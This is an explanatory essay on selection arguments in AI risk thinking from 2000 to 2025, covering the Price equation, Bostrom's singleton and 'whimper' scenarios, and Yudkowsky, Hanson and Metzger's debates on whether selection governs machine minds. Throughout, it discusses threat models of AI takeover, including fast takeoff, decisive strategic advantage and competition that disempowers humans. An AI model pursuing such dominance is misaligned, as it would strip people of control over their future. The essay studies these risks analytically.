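# Selection arguments in AI risk thought, 2000 to 2025: how they lost standing and regained it

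## What is a selection argument, and what is a singleton?

Writers on AI risk study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm, up to the permanent loss of human control over the future. Some of them use selection arguments, which come from evolutionary biology. A selection argument is an argument that differences in survival, copying or growth within a population will decide which traits prevail, whatever anyone intends. The population may consist of AI systems, the firms that build them, or states. For instance, if firms that hand decisions to machines grow faster than firms that keep people in charge, an economy with many competing firms will come to consist mostly of machine-run firms, even though nobody planned it.

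The people who discussed AI risk on mailing lists in the late 1990s, and in papers soon afterwards, knew about selection arguments. But for roughly two decades, most of them gave more attention to the danger that one AI would improve so quickly that it took control before any rival could respond. Selection arguments came back in the 2020s with the work of the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Dan Hendrycks, and with *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about humans slowly losing influence as machines take over their work. Following the dispute requires some theory of natural selection and a few terms for who holds power in the world, most of them from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

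### The conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin wrote the most cited modern statement of Darwin's theory. His paper *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced the theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. He wrote that the population will change as long as these principles hold.

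Lewontin's wording requires offspring to inherit fitness, the biologists' term for success in leaving descendants. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that this requirement is too strict. Suppose that tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and that height runs in families. Average height will rise in the next generation even if height then stops affecting reproduction. The conditions are therefore variation in a trait, inheritance of that trait rather than of fitness, and differences in reproduction that go with the trait.

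Selection can occur without scarcity. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share grows, although neither takes anything from the other. Godfrey-Smith also allows for variation that is deliberately or otherwise directed towards an improvement, which matters for AI because engineers design new versions on purpose. Selection can also work through human choice. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Harris (2026) models programs that design their own successors, and defines a program's fitness as the computing resources that people allocate to its descendants. Even if each customer or manager chooses carefully, their combined choices may produce an outcome that none of them chose.

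The conditions don't always predict whether a population will change. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that each split into exactly two, one every day and the other every second day. Both have the same number of offspring per individual, yet the fast type multiplies by 2 each day and the slow type by about 1.41. For software, which can copy itself in minutes, growth per unit of time is the relevant measure. Other populations meet the conditions but don't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the case of two types that each spread only while rare, so the population settles at a stable mixture. An argument that one type of AI will prevail therefore also needs a reason why its advantage would last once it is common.

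### The Price equation and a worked example

Around 1970 the population geneticist George Price found a formula that divides the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect inheritance:

W × ΔZ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ × Δzᵢ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- zᵢ is the value of the trait in member i of the population, and ΔZ is the change in the average value from one generation to the next.
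- wᵢ is the number of descendants that member i leaves, and W is the average of these numbers.
- Δzᵢ is the difference between the average trait of member i's descendants and member i's own trait.
- Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and E is the average over the whole population.

The covariance is positive when members with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants. The other term, which biologists call transmission bias, is zero when copies are perfect.

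Suppose a population has 99 agents of a steady type, which keeps its numbers, and one of a growing type, which multiplies by 1.5 each period. (Each agent can stand for a thousand, so fractions of an agent are not a problem.) Let z be 1 for the growing type and 0 for the steady type, so that its average, Z, is the growing type's share, 0.01. The average number of descendants, W, is (99 × 1 + 1 × 1.5) / 100, or 1.005. With only two types, the covariance between z and the number of descendants is the product of the types' shares and the gap between their growth factors, which is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.00495. Dividing by W gives a change in Z of about 0.0049, so the growing type's share rises from 1% to about 1.49%. Counting the agents directly gives the same result, since 1.5 out of 100.5 is 1.49%.

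After t periods the growing type has 1.5^t members, and it becomes the majority when that number passes 99, which takes 12 periods. If the type grows by only 5% a period, this takes 95 periods.

| Periods elapsed | Share if it grows by 50% | Share if it grows by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.49% | 1.05% |
| 6 | 10.3% | 1.34% |
| 12 | 56.7% | 1.78% |
| 24 | 99.4% | 3.15% |
| 95 | nearly 100% | 51.0% |

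The share changes slowly at first and fastest in the middle. When the two types are equal in number, a growth rate of 50% moves the share by ten percentage points in one period. In the 5% case, someone who measured after 24 periods would find the type at about 3% of the population and might well dismiss it.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) distinguishes two ways a type can be outcompeted. Its competitors may take its resources until it dies out, or it may keep its numbers while its share of the population and of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. The example is of the second kind, since the steady agents never lose a member. Many selection arguments about human beings and AI require only this second kind.

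Imperfect inheritance can cancel the advantage of a 50% growth rate. If a third of the growing type's descendants turn out steady, the transmission term is 0.01 × 1.5 × (−1/3), or −0.005. This slightly outweighs the 0.00495 from selection, so the growing type's share falls from 1% to 0.995%.

The equation is of limited use for forecasts about AI, because filling it in requires already knowing how many descendants each member left. The philosopher Jun Otsuka, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on this point, objects that a prediction made with it would presuppose the information it was meant to supply. The figures of 12 and 95 periods depend on a further assumption, that the growth rates stay fixed. A forecast about competing AIs is only as good as its reasons for making an assumption of that sort.

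The other limit is that a trait can covary with growth without causing it. *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), written around 1971 and published after Price's death, gives the example of a prospector who picks out rocks by the visible gold in them. If gold and silver occur together, he also ends up with a good deal of silver that he never looked for. Similarly, an unwanted disposition that does nothing for sales could spread through a population of AI systems if it tends to occur alongside a trait that increases sales.

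### Sorting and cumulative adaptation

After 95 periods in the worked example, every agent is a copy of a type that existed at the start, and only the proportions have changed. This is sorting, a change in the shares of existing types, which can happen in one round and needs no new design. (Vrba and Gould (1986), in *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection*, use the word more strictly, to mean only differential birth and death, and reserve "selection" for a cause of it.) Cumulative adaptation builds complex traits by selection over many generations with faithful inheritance. Darwin's standard case is the vertebrate eye. A patch of light-sensitive cells becomes an eye through a great many small improvements, each of which spreads through the population before the next one arises. Without that spread, the whole sequence would have to occur by luck in a single line of descent. Copying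 must also be accurate enough for each improvement to survive until the next.

In *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, the economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) make a related distinction between two kinds of selection among firms. In subset selection, bankruptcies remove some firms, which changes the average firm, perhaps within days. Each round uses up variety, so the process eventually halts. In generative selection, firms or their habits replicate with errors and recombinations, so new variants keep arriving and the process can go on indefinitely. They add that neither kind implies improvement.

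Much of the later disagreement depends on whether an author means sorting or cumulative adaptation. If a dozen AI systems are on the market and customers abandon the cautious ones because they are slower, that is sorting, and it might take only one sales season. The prediction that AIs will evolve elaborate skills of deception that no developer designed is a claim about cumulative adaptation, which requires many generations and reliable copying, or a substitute such as deliberate redesign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk since around 2000, drew up his list of conditions for selection with cumulative adaptation in mind. An objection that those conditions are not met may refute an argument about cumulative adaptation without refuting one about sorting.

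### What can be the unit of selection

The unit of selection is the thing whose spread one compares. Lewontin stated his principles without mentioning genes, and he concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, from molecules to species. He cites experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules replicate in a test tube. When a substance that hinders RNA synthesis was present, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on its surroundings.

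Price went further and counted the rise and fall of firms, products and scientific hypotheses as selection. In cases like these it helps to separate the thing that people or machines copy, which philosophers of biology call a replicator, from the thing that succeeds or fails in the world, which they call an interactor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as an entity that meets its environment as a cohesive whole. In Hodgson and Knudsen's economics, firms are interactors and their routines are replicators. With AI, the replicator might be a model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour), a training recipe or a management practice, while the interactor is a product or company that wins or loses customers. A practice such as skipping safety tests can spread through a whole industry by imitation, even if no firm fails.

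Selection at one level can also work against selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* whose altered particles crowd out the normal ones inside a cell. A cell left with only altered particles dies, so both kinds persist. A reckless AI agent might win internal contests for budget at a company and then ruin the company. Price's equation extends to such cases with one term for the covariance between groups and another for the average covariance within them. These quantities may not be measurable in practice, and Lewontin remarked in 1970 that theory about selection on units other than the individual organism had far outrun direct evidence.

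### Training is a different comparison

A second evolutionary analogy, common in writing on AI, is easy to confuse with selection arguments. It compares the training of one system with the evolution of one species. Evolution shaped humans for reproductive success, yet people pursue other things. Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks, and that hardly anyone does. By analogy, an AI trained to score well on some measure may end up with other goals. This argument is about how a single system gets its goals, so it would be just as strong if only one AI ever existed.

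The two comparisons share some mathematics, since Price also counted trial-and-error learning as a form of selection, but their populations differ. In trial-and-error learning, candidate behaviours compete inside one learner, whereas in a selection argument the competitors are whole systems, firms or states. The argument can hold even if every competitor has exactly the goals its maker wanted, because an obedient system that serves a ruthless owner may spread as well as any other.

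### Singleton, multipolar scenario, fast takeoff

Discussions of one AI taking control use the term "singleton". Bostrom (2005) defined it in *What is a Singleton?*, a short note published in a journal in 2006, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

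The concept of a singleton is broader than world government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers give preferential treatment to one another. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify, however, if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton may contain many different agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does. It need not be good, and the *Singleton* page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the early debate on AI risk, notes that one might destroy civilisation on coming to power. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

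A multipolar scenario is a future in which several powers or AI systems compete and none can dictate to the rest. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI that happens too quickly for rivals to catch up. A decisive strategic advantage, a phrase Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* (2014), is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In his earlier note, he called this a "decisive lead" and wrote that an agency with a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, and so become a singleton.

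In the standard story, a fast takeoff gives one project a decisive strategic advantage, and the project then forms a singleton. These events need not occur together. States could create a singleton by treaty without a takeoff, several projects could take off together and leave the world multipolar, and the holder of a decisive advantage might choose not to use it. When events do follow the standard story, selection has little time to act. If a period in the worked example is a year and the takeoff lasts a month, the growing type still makes up close to 1% of the population when competition ends.

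Selection cannot act on a population of one, because its members do not vary and the covariance between trait and growth is therefore zero. The sole member may still change, but only through alteration or copying errors, which belong to the other term of Price's equation. Agents inside a singleton can still compete with one another, but under rules the singleton sets, and Bostrom's case for having a singleton depends on its power to set those rules.

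## Why did Bostrom think in 2004 that only a singleton could control evolution?

Bostrom's first full case for a singleton answered a selection argument and grew out of his work on existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorted these risks into four classes. "Bangs" are relatively sudden disasters that cause extinction. In "crunches", human life continues but never reaches a posthuman stage, meaning a society of beings with much greater capacities and longer lives than people have now. In "shrieks", such a society arises but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In "whimpers", a posthuman civilisation arises and then slowly evolves until the things people value have disappeared or survive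 only to a minuscule degree.

Bostrom's list of existential risks includes a superintelligence with badly chosen goals twice, as a bang and as a shriek. The first of the whimpers is the erosion of human values by evolution. He gave only one other whimper a significant probability, conquest by a hostile alien civilisation, and was content to leave that to future generations. But he thought evolutionary erosion was already an important concern for long-term strategy. It might take a long time to play out, but near-term choices could determine whether it began, and once begun, it might be impossible to stop.

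Bostrom had already tied the singleton to selection in November 1998, when he told the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology, that he was still looking for a good definition of the word (Bostrom 1998). He explained it by contrast with the Darwinian race to colonise space described in a paper by the economist Robin Hanson. Such a race could not take place under a singleton, he argued, because it would be wasteful for the world as a whole. Bostrom circulated a draft on the evolutionary danger in May 2001, printed an eleven-step outline of it as an appendix to *Existential Risks*, and published the finished essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, in 2004.

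### Against trusting evolution

In the essay, Bostrom challenged what he called the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution (biological, cultural or technological) has so far brought more complexity, more consciousness and better lives, which is good reason to expect it to continue doing so.

One objection is that life's record may be luck. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, observers would find themselves on one of the others, looking back on an unbroken run of success. They would see this history whether life's prospects in general were good or bad, so it is weak evidence either way. Bostrom mentions this objection but rests his case on another, that even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, nothing guarantees that further evolution will go in a direction people would like. In *The Future of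 Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) recommended the phrase "technological development" over "progress" for a similar reason, that growing capability need not make things better.

He then described two ways in which life could become more complex and more productive while losing everything of value. In the scenario he called the Mindless Outsourcers, some people become emulations, which he called uploads, and make many copies of themselves. Researchers learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that conform to a common standard work together better and earn more. An emulation can then rent arithmetic instead of knowing it, hire a language module to express its thoughts, and eventually pay an executive module to read its goals and run its affairs. Emulations that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, like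 people who knit their own cardigans, and over time others outcompete them.

Bostrom's complaint is that the result might be a rich and technically advanced society in which nothing is conscious. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans as such, since he thinks a mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons. He allows that the most efficient bundle of modules could be roughly the size of a human mind, because a mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module. But human minds may be the best design only for brains that cannot copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data, and emulations would have neither limit.

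In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, consciousness survives but its pleasures disappear. People enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship because enjoying them helped their ancestors. In future, a taste for unending drab work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output may spread fastest.

### Why the present is a poor guide

Bostrom argues that the present world looks unlike both scenarios because humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their evolved dispositions do not fit present conditions. Incomes have risen for two centuries, people spend much of their time on things that do not help them reproduce, and couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stopped changing, he expects that selection would close the gap, perhaps by producing a direct desire for offspring or an aversion to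 birth control. Cultures that favour large families might close it faster, such as the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and averages nine children per woman. Bostrom (2009) added that the sect has kept growing although many members leave. He also wrote that under frozen conditions Malthus, the economist who expected population growth to hold down workers' living standards, "would eventually be vindicated".

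Emulations would remove the limits on population growth much sooner. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Pregnancy and childhood limit how fast humans multiply, but a copied mind is an adult at once, and Bostrom suggests that a population of such minds could double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single emulation would become more than a billion in 30 days. Expansion into space would not help for long, because even if settlers moved outwards in every direction at the speed of light, the rate at which they gained resources would grow only with the square of time, while unrestrained copying would increase the population exponentially. A welfare programme that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt, and without social limits on copying, average income would fall until frequent copying became unaffordable.

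Given emulations and no limits on copying, it follows almost by arithmetic that competition would be severe. But a population living near subsistence might still be conscious and tell jokes. Bostrom therefore has to deal with a more hopeful idea from biology, that many apparently useless activities are costly signals (displays that are hard to fake and so reveal health, wealth or skill). The peacock's tail is the standard example. If art and wit work this way, they might survive because they advertise other abilities.

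Bostrom cannot rule this out, but he gives several reasons for doubt. Many natural displays serve to attract mates, which emulations would not need because they would reproduce by copying. Advanced agents could also let an auditor inspect them directly, as a bank checks a borrower's statements instead of judging his wealth by his watch. And displays that use up resources need not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by destroying their wealth in public. These points do not show that play would vanish, but they are enough for Bostrom's aim of undermining confidence that it would last.

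### Why preventing mutants fails

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for those who stay conscious and keep doing the things that people value for their own sake. They could lose out in either of the ways described earlier, by going extinct or by holding a shrinking share of the world. In his 2002 outline he was unsure whether a shrinking share would count as an existential disaster, and said that it depended on how much potential was lost. By 2004 he had decided that it would be a disaster in any case, because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. This is a judgement about value, and someone who cared only that existing people and their descendants went on living well could accept a shrinking share, as long as nobody took what they had.

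Bostrom saw two possible remedies: preventing non-eudaemonic agents from arising, and changing the fitness function, the rule that links an agent's traits to its success in spreading.

Copying errors in digital minds look easy to prevent. Engineers could encrypt a replicator so that almost any random change would destroy it, and check each copy against the original before running it. But new kinds of agent can also come from combining modules, adding new abilities, growing up or exposure to new ideas. To block all of these, a society might have to ban experiment and reorganisation, and Bostrom considers such a static world undesirable in itself.

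The greater difficulty is that the first population would already contain the variation that selection needs. Bostrom assumes that some people alive today, if they were emulations, would copy themselves many times and gladly give up leisure to spread further. Error-free copying would preserve their dispositions along with everyone else's. The covariance between trait and growth in Price's equation would therefore remain, and it would be enough to make those dispositions more common. Preventing this at the source would require those people to disappear, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way for that to happen.

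In *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, Wilson (2004) replied to several people on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and its consequences. One of them, Sebastian Hagen, had written that an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might well be among the first things he made after uploading. He added that his opinion of Bostrom's policies was probably biased, since they would penalise some of his possible future selves. One message doesn't show how common this attitude was, but the argument requires only a few people willing to make such minds.

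### Changing the rules of success

The remaining option is to change the fitness function. A ban on outsourcing would work but would be costly, since outsourcing is by assumption the most productive way to do many tasks. Bostrom prefers to subsidise eudaemonic agents and tax outsourcing enough for them to go on thriving. He denies that this amounts to propping up the weak, because the way a society is organised already helps to determine which types are strong. The policy need not drive out every other kind of agent. Property-owning robots without feelings, for instance, might increase total wealth so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more, despite a smaller share.

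Bostrom gives three reasons why people who value eudaemonic lives might need a government to preserve them, even if they can spend their own money on them. Non-eudaemonic agents might steal, either openly or by influencing legislation, and because they produce more, resources would on balance flow towards them. Nobody yet owns the resources of space, so these would go to whoever expanded fastest, even if all existing property rights were respected. Values may also change over very long periods, and the eudaemonic type would dwindle unless it gained as many converts as it lost.

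His remaining reply is that the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. A million people may all want such lives to exist in the distant future, but each knows that a single contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else. Eudaemonic life then disappears, although everyone would have preferred a common fund. This reply is the strongest of the three because it requires neither theft nor any change in values. By itself, though, it supports only a public subsidy, which an ordinary state could provide.

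### Selection one level up

Bostrom thought an ordinary state would not be enough because states compete with each other too. Suppose that half of a society consists of outsourcers, who multiply by 1.5 each period, and half of hobbyists, whose numbers stay constant. A tax on the outsourcers subsidises the hobbyists so that both types multiply by 1.25. Their shares then stay equal, so there is no covariance within the society and selection there has stopped. But a neighbouring society with no tax and no hobbyists multiplies by 1.5, so there is still a covariance between societies. If the two start at the same size, the taxing society has 14% of the total after 10 periods and 1% after 25. Even if the untaxed society starts with 1% of the total, it has more than half after 26 periods.

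Competitive pressure could take effect well before any power is overrun. Powers that foresee the outcome may cut their eudaemonic policies in advance, so results that would otherwise take many generations appear almost at once. The 2002 outline makes a similar point about individuals, who could modify themselves as soon as they predicted where competition was heading.

A singleton escapes this because it has no competitors, so no rival can profit if it is less productive than it might be. Bostrom thinks it could be a minimal structure that leaves most people's lives alone and permits experiment, because it would keep the ability to step in if some development threatened its constitution. He mentions several routes to it, including better surveillance and lie detection, deliberate diplomacy, and a series of cataclysms that discredited a divided world. None of them requires a single AI to race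 ahead of its rivals, as happens in the takeoff story at the centre of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

### Alliances and the breadth of the word

Bostrom weakened one of his own premises in a part of the essay headed "Detour". He doubted that less efficient agents would die out if property rights broke down and agents fought over resources, although an ecologist would expect them to. Intelligent agents can form alliances, and these would probably include both kinds of agent. Advanced agents might even be able to bind themselves to an alliance permanently and prove it, perhaps by letting others scan their minds. Rival coalitions would then bid for members, and eudaemonic agents who made a good bargain with the eventual winner would be safe forever.

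Bostrom argues that even if no one built a singleton first, an alliance that preserved valued traits by winning a war would in effect be one. It would be a global regime that enforced basic laws, and it would have to manage competition among its own members to prevent its overthrow. People could create such a regime directly and avoid the war.

Bostrom's answer is sound, but it depends on how broadly he defines "singleton". Besides the shared moral code, he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as one. If every arrangement that dependably restrains competition everywhere is a singleton, then it is nearly true by definition that only a singleton could control evolution. The substantial claim is that partial arrangements fail, such as a treaty that most powers sign and a few do not. How soon they fail depends on how much of a competitive disadvantage the eudaemonic policies impose and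 on whether outsiders are free to expand. The detour is also less comforting than it looks, because agents whose share had already fallen to 1% would have little to offer a coalition.

Bostrom's account of a singleton that spreads through space has a further tension. To keep distant colonies loyal, he suggests giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. Better verification would then bring the chance of defection ever closer to zero. Yet a few pages earlier he had argued that nobody could reliably keep growing, learning minds from acquiring unwanted dispositions. Fixing one desire is easier than fixing a whole character, and a singleton on one planet could correct mistakes afterwards. But across interstellar distances correction would take years at best, so control would depend on the colonists' loyalty. As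 a fallback, he proposes postponing wide colonisation until the technology of control is good enough.

### What he did not claim

Bostrom says that he has no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption that the bad outcomes are the default. His thesis is that if they are, only a singleton could prevent them. He treats what policies make sense today as a separate question, because a singleton that reduced some risks could increase others, including the risk that an oppressive regime would become global and permanent. His 2002 classification of existential risks had already listed a misguided world government that stops technological progress as a crunch and a repressive global regime as a shriek. A singleton formed to prevent a whimper could therefore itself be an existential disaster, and he did not estimate which danger was greater.

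*Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, an exchange on the Extropians list in 2000, contains an earlier and blunter form of this worry. It concerned the "Sysop", a proposed superintelligence that would set the rules of the world much as system software sets the rules of a computer. One participant advised thinking of the Sysop as an operating system, not an enemy. Another replied that operating systems can be enemies too, citing his experience as a Windows 95 user.

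### Do valued traits cost anything?

Bostrom's whole argument depends on consciousness and play making an agent less competitive. He gives reasons why they might, but he says that fitness-maximisers prevail over eudaemonic agents "by assumption". The disadvantage could be small, since even the 5% advantage in the earlier worked example was eventually enough. But it must persist, and there must be no niche in which the eudaemonic type does better. Play illustrates the risk of assuming such a disadvantage. Bostrom conceded in 2002 that it presumably evolved in humans and other primates because it was useful, so an observer who had assumed it wasted energy would have wrongly predicted its disappearance.

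In the SL4 discussion of October 2004, Jeff Medina argued that nobody would gain anything by engineering subjective experience out of the mind. He pointed out that blind people are not fitter than sighted people, and he thought it an open question whether a sufficiently intelligent, self-aware being could lack consciousness at all. Wilson, who counted himself among those trying to build such systems, disagreed. He saw human subjectivity as a bundle of biases and blind spots, and expected a mind designed for correct reasoning to be substantially more efficient on the same hardware. But he granted that minds could be improved massively, perhaps indefinitely, without removing subjectivity. Neither man had evidence beyond analogy and general theory. If Wilson is right on both counts, conscious agents could improve greatly and still fall behind agents without subjectivity, which is all Bostrom's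 argument requires.

Hagen raised a different objection, that efficiency might not matter. Hagen argued that two civilisations are unlikely to reach superintelligence at nearly the same time, so the first would have an overwhelming lead whether or not it indulged its hobbyists. Wilson replied that the competition to worry about was between agents within a single civilisation. Hagen also asked what right anyone had to declare an alien society morally insignificant without being able to understand it. Wilson answered that people have to decide which of the competing possible futures to aim for.

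Wilson saw danger in Hagen's eagerness to remake himself as a pure worker, because it led to a universe full of selfish replicators. He thought it justified Bostrom's singleton, which he equated with the Sysop, unless people adopted Yudkowsky's proposal of collective volition. Under collective volition, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people were more intelligent and better informed. Wilson wrote that he had already given up his libertarian ideals over the realities of posthuman life. In the same message he predicted that failure with the first superhuman AI would end the world after at most a brief moment of terror. He feared both sudden catastrophe and slow selection, and did not treat either as a reason to dismiss the other.

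He also wrote that even under a Sysop that stopped its subjects from harming one another, meaningful competition would continue unless minds with subjectivity lived apart from minds without it. Bostrom would manage the same problem with taxes and property law. When Hagen objected that such rules would destroy a good deal of problem-solving efficiency, Wilson answered that lower efficiency only makes things take longer, and asked why anyone would need to hurry once somebody had dealt with the competition.

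## Why did Yudkowsky deny that natural selection would govern machine minds?

In January 2004, nine months before the SL4 list discussed Bostrom's essay, its members argued about whether natural selection would act on superintelligent machines at all. Yudkowsky thought selection would hardly matter. He had held this view since at least 1998, but his later reasons for it are much stronger than his early ones.

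### On the Extropians list, 1996 to 2000

In September 1996 a member of the Extropians list suggested that each star system might contain only one superintelligence, and that all of them might have concluded that star travel wastes resources. Hanson replied that we should expect diversity unless some process pushes minds towards conformity. He also doubted that the first superintelligence would improve itself quickly. People, companies and nations can all change rapidly, he wrote, but it is much harder to change rapidly in useful ways.

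Two years later Yudkowsky defended rapid self-improvement to Hanson. He was working on plans for a "seed AI", a program that would improve its own design. Hanson drew on the long growth of human knowledge and skill, in which people made the easy improvements first, large easy gains were rare, and the whole economy improved together. Yudkowsky answered that in human history one process had improved another, as evolution improved the brain, and that a program improving itself would behave differently. Either each gain in intelligence would make the next one big enough to sustain the process or it would not, so he expected sudden jumps between bottlenecks. If Hanson was right, many minds would grow side by side and selection could act on their differences. If Yudkowsky was right, one program might leave the others behind before those differences mattered. (The two men debated this at length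 in 2008.)

In late 1998 another member, Eugene Leitl, asked whether Yudkowsky meant that evolution would not exist after the Singularity, the expected moment when superhuman intelligence transforms the world. Yudkowsky replied by listing their differing assumptions. He took Leitl to assume that there would be many entities with conflicting goals, that evolution was nearly always the best way to make something robust, and that intelligent design was inherently fragile. Yudkowsky assumed that moral truth was objective, so all sufficiently intelligent minds would adopt the same goals and have nothing to compete over. He thought evolution was the best method only where there was no intelligence, and that designs were fragile because human designers can attend to only one thing at a time.

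Leitl also argued that a civilisation of identical minds would be unstable, because a mutation in one copy could spread quickly through the rest. Yudkowsky answered that the complexity of attackers that arise by random error increases only with the logarithm of computing power. Finding a particular n-bit program by chance takes about 2^n tries, so 10^30 tries would find one of about 100 bits, and doubling the tries would add only one bit. Defences could therefore grow just as slowly and still keep up. This is persuasive for programs that arise from nothing, but much less so for small errors in a program that can already copy itself, where changing a few bits might remove a limit on copying. Yudkowsky also set aside deliberate attacks, which he did not believe would happen. With no competition there would be nobody to attack, but that assumed the minds' goals would converge.

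The argument resumed in September 2000, when a list member predicted that intelligent beings would share instead of competing. Christian Weisgerber replied, "You are lunch." He argued that evolution follows mathematically wherever there are replicating agents, mutation and limited resources, and that self-redesign is just another kind of mutation. He also thought a ban on replication would not last, because the first agent to develop the ability would overrun the rest. Another participant added that resources would become scarce at once, since copying a program is much faster than building new hardware. A member who signed as Samantha thought that machines could copy themselves as perfectly as they wished, but she conceded that the shortage of hardware would make competition likely.

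### Metzger's case on SL4

The computer scientist Perry Metzger made a similar argument on SL4. He wrote that getting rid of selection would be like getting rid of gravitation, since limited resources and several competitors that pass on their characteristics are enough to produce selection. Yudkowsky answered with a list of further conditions, and Metzger addressed them one by one on 4 January 2004.

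| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's answer |
|---|---|
| Frequent death, to free up resources | Many single-celled organisms have no fixed lifespan and still evolve, and death will remain common when less prepared entities meet better prepared ones |
| Several competing types with heritable traits | Any change produces more than one type |
| Substantial variation in those traits | Variation arises with time, and different experiences may be enough |
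| Substantial variation in reproductive success | Slight advantages accumulate like compound interest |
| Correlation between heritable traits and success | This matters less when entities design their descendants |
| Repetition over many generations | Breeders have changed animals astoundingly in six to twelve generations |

Metzger was right about compound interest. In the earlier worked example, a 5% advantage was enough for a rare type to become the majority without any agent dying. Death or something like it matters only when resources run out, and even then an AI system can lose its computers to a competitor without anything people would ordinarily call a death.

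His answer on correlation is his weakest. Selection has no effect on a trait that is unconnected to success in spreading, whether a random mutation or an engineer produced it. Design can still change the next generation without selection. This favours Yudkowsky, who wrote in the same exchange that intelligence is "a vastly faster optimization process" than natural selection.

Metzger's breeding example, the Russian experiments in domesticating wild animals, supports less than he wanted. A breeder who selects strictly within each litter can bring out existing tendencies in a few generations, but cannot build a new organ that way. The example is therefore good evidence that selection can sort existing variation quickly, but poor evidence for rapid cumulative adaptation.

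Yudkowsky also said that selection uses up the variation it depends on, while Metzger pointed to the billions of species in the world. Both can be right, because mutation keeps replacing the variation that selection removes. In machines, engineers or the machines themselves could replace it much faster.

### The seven conditions of 2007

*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, which Yudkowsky published on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2007, opens with Metzger's remark about gravitation. Yudkowsky objects that it gives no idea of how much selection there would be. He gives seven conditions:

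1. There are entities that replicate.
2. Their characteristics vary substantially.
3. Their rates of reproduction vary substantially.
4. The correlation between characteristics and reproduction persists.
5. Inheritance is accurate over many generations.
6. New individuals frequently make up a significant part of the breeding population.
7. All of this remains true through many repetitions.

A summary reposted on LessWrong in 2011 adds continuing sources of new variation to the list of conditions, which is necessary if selection uses up variation. The conditions do not include converging goals, so the argument no longer depends on Yudkowsky's 1998 theory about morality.

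Yudkowsky's conclusion also changed. In 2004 he had said that his conditions together produce "a noticeable amount of selection pressure", and in 2007 he said that they produce enough to build complex adaptations. The later claim is much easier to defend, because a population can change noticeably in a single round if its members already differ. The title of the 2007 post still suggests that firms and nanodevices do not evolve in any sense. Yudkowsky supports it with Price's equation, but the equation applies even to a single generation.

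### Why firms inherit too little

Yudkowsky agrees that firms compete, sometimes die and occasionally produce offspring. But he objects that a spinoff resembles its parent only loosely, because much of a firm's character comes from its leading managers, who cannot be copied. DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. He argues that if great-great-grandchildren no longer resemble their great-great-grandparents, the effects of selection can accumulate over only about four generations.

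To see how strong this limit is, suppose each round of selection adds one unit to the average level of a trait, and each generation keeps 80% of the total gain. The gain then levels off at 4 units, however many rounds follow. If each generation keeps 99%, it levels off at 99 units.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene with a 3% advantage, which takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, after which another gene that depends on it can arise. The figure comes from the approximation 2 ln(N)/s, where N is the population size and s is the advantage. A population of a billion would need 1,382 generations. A new gene with this advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading, because a single mutant's line usually dies out at random early on.

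Both obstacles are smaller for AI systems. A developer can release a new design in a million copies at once, so it does not have to survive as a lone mutant. A type with the same 3% advantage that starts at 1% of the population makes up more than half of it after 156 generations, or about five months if customers reconsider their choice every day.

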